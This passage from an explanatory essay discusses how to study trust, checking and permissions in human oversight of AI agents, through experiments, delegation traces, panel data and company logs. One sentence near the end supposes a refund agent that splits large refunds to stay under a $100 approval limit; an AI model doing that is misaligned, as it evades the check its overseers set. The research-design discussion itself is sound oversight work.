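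| Trust drives the other two one way | Cheaper checks or wider permissions change trust, or a rise in trust changes neither checking nor the permissions people choose |
| All three follow a common cause | With reliability and stakes held fixed, changing one variable changes another |

The better record might well reduce checking while easier checks raise trust. That would refute all four hypotheses in their simple forms. The variables would depend on one another, but with effects in opposite directions, as in the equations with b and c. These effects would also produce the feedback loop in which a good record leads to less checking and therefore less evidence.

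The record alone can't distinguish the one-way hypothesis from every version of the common-cause hypothesis. Participants can respond only to how reliable they think the agent is, and the record changes what they think. If they then trust the agent more and check it less, the added trust may have reduced the checking, or their new estimate of the agent's error rate may have caused both changes. Changing the wait or the permissions wouldn't help to distinguish the hypotheses, because under both of them neither change affects trust.

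The study could add a group in which everyone sees the same record, but half get reports from an agent that writes in a warmer tone. If the warmer tone raised trust and reduced checking without changing people's paid estimates of the error rate, perceived reliability could not have caused both changes. This would suggest that trust affects checking, but would not prove it, because tone might affect checking directly, for instance by making people reluctant to question a friendly message. If tone changed the estimates too, the test could not separate the effect of trust from that of perceived reliability.

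Researchers should also be careful when they find no effect. With 350 people per group and one decision each, the 95% confidence interval extends about seven percentage points on either side of the estimate, so a measured effect of zero is compatible with a real change of up to seven points. Before they begin, the researchers should state the smallest effect that would matter. They should then reject a predicted effect only if the whole interval falls below that size. They also need to confirm that each lever changed its own variable, because if the two records produce the same level of trust, the experiment hasn't tested the effects of trust.

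### Recording delegation as it happens

An experiment with refunds reduces oversight to one decision per round, whereas real delegation involves a series of decisions. Chiatti and colleagues, whose own study measured only intended delegation, proposed recording what people do with an AI system while they work. They write the record of one task, t, as

D(t) = ⟨s, o, r⟩

Scope, s, is how much of the task the person hands over and how central that part is. Oversight, o, is the checking that follows, such as inspecting evidence or verifying an answer independently. Recovery, r, is whether the person notices a problem, takes back control and fixes the problem. Chiatti and colleagues call these three together an enacted delegation trace.

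At the online shop, an engineer might ask the code agent to diagnose a checkout fault and write the repair, but keep the decision to merge it. She reads one of the three files the agent changed and runs a test with a discounted order. The total is wrong, so she rewrites that part herself. A record that labelled the task "delegated" or "verified" would omit most of this. The three parts also need to be interpreted together. Chiatti and colleagues point out that someone who delegates a lot and steps in at the right time may be overseeing the system better than someone who delegates little and never looks at it.

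Each trace would describe the circumstances, including time pressure, how competent the person thinks the AI system is, and what they think is at risk. A program would build the trace from ordinary actions such as assigning, opening, editing and rejecting work. Occasional questions about trust would show where people's attitudes differ from their behaviour, without interrupting every decision.

Chiatti and colleagues have not yet carried out their proposal. They suggest starting with students who watch recorded lessons and answer questions with an AI assistant's help. Researchers would vary the time available, the points at stake, the errors in the assistant's answers and what students are shown of its past performance. The study could use all three levers if it also varied the assistant's permissions and how much effort it takes to check its answers.

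The proposal has two weaknesses as a test of interdependence. First, perceived competence is very close to trust, so controlling for it could remove some of trust's effect on delegation. Second, recovery is visible only when something goes wrong. If an engineer never takes back control, we can't tell from the trace whether the engineer was inattentive or the agent made no errors, unless errors were planted.

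### Panel data and company logs

Laboratory results may not apply to people who work with the same agent for a year. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most discussion of human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial verification tasks. Researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

Panel data, which follow the same people over time, would help show which change comes first. Researchers could ask engineers about their trust every month and see whether someone whose trust rises above their own average in March checks less than usual in April. They could also test whether more checking than usual in March precedes higher trust in April. Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of stable differences such as temperament and skill, but not of causes that change over time.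 A model upgrade in March might raise trust at once and reduce checking a few weeks later, which would look the same as trust reducing checking.

A panel should also record when the agent fails. The National Academies review cites evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do, and that trust can take time to recover. An engineer whose trust fell sharply in March might still be regaining it in June, so an analysis that assumed failures and successes had equal effects would estimate her trust poorly.

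Company logs cover far more decisions than any experiment. They can include every change in an agent's permissions, which files a reviewer opened and for how long, and which actions someone later reversed. They don't measure trust, so the company would need to add a short questionnaire. Managers should not see the answers, because engineers who think their employer wants them to like the agent may say they trust it even if they don't.

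Logs become much more useful when a company changes something for reasons unrelated to trust or reliability. A company that plans to give every team's agent wider permissions could draw lots to decide which teams go first. For a few months, the teams still waiting would show what would have happened without the change. The company could introduce a faster code review tool in the same way, so that checking would take less time.

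Existing rules can also provide a test. If the shop requires approval for refunds above $100, the agent may pay $99 alone but must ask about $101. The stakes are almost identical, so if how often staff open the order changes sharply at $100, the cause is probably the agent's permission to act alone. The comparison applies only to refunds near $100, and it would fail if the agent had learned to split larger refunds into smaller ones. Researchers could check for splitting by counting how many refunds fall just below the limit.
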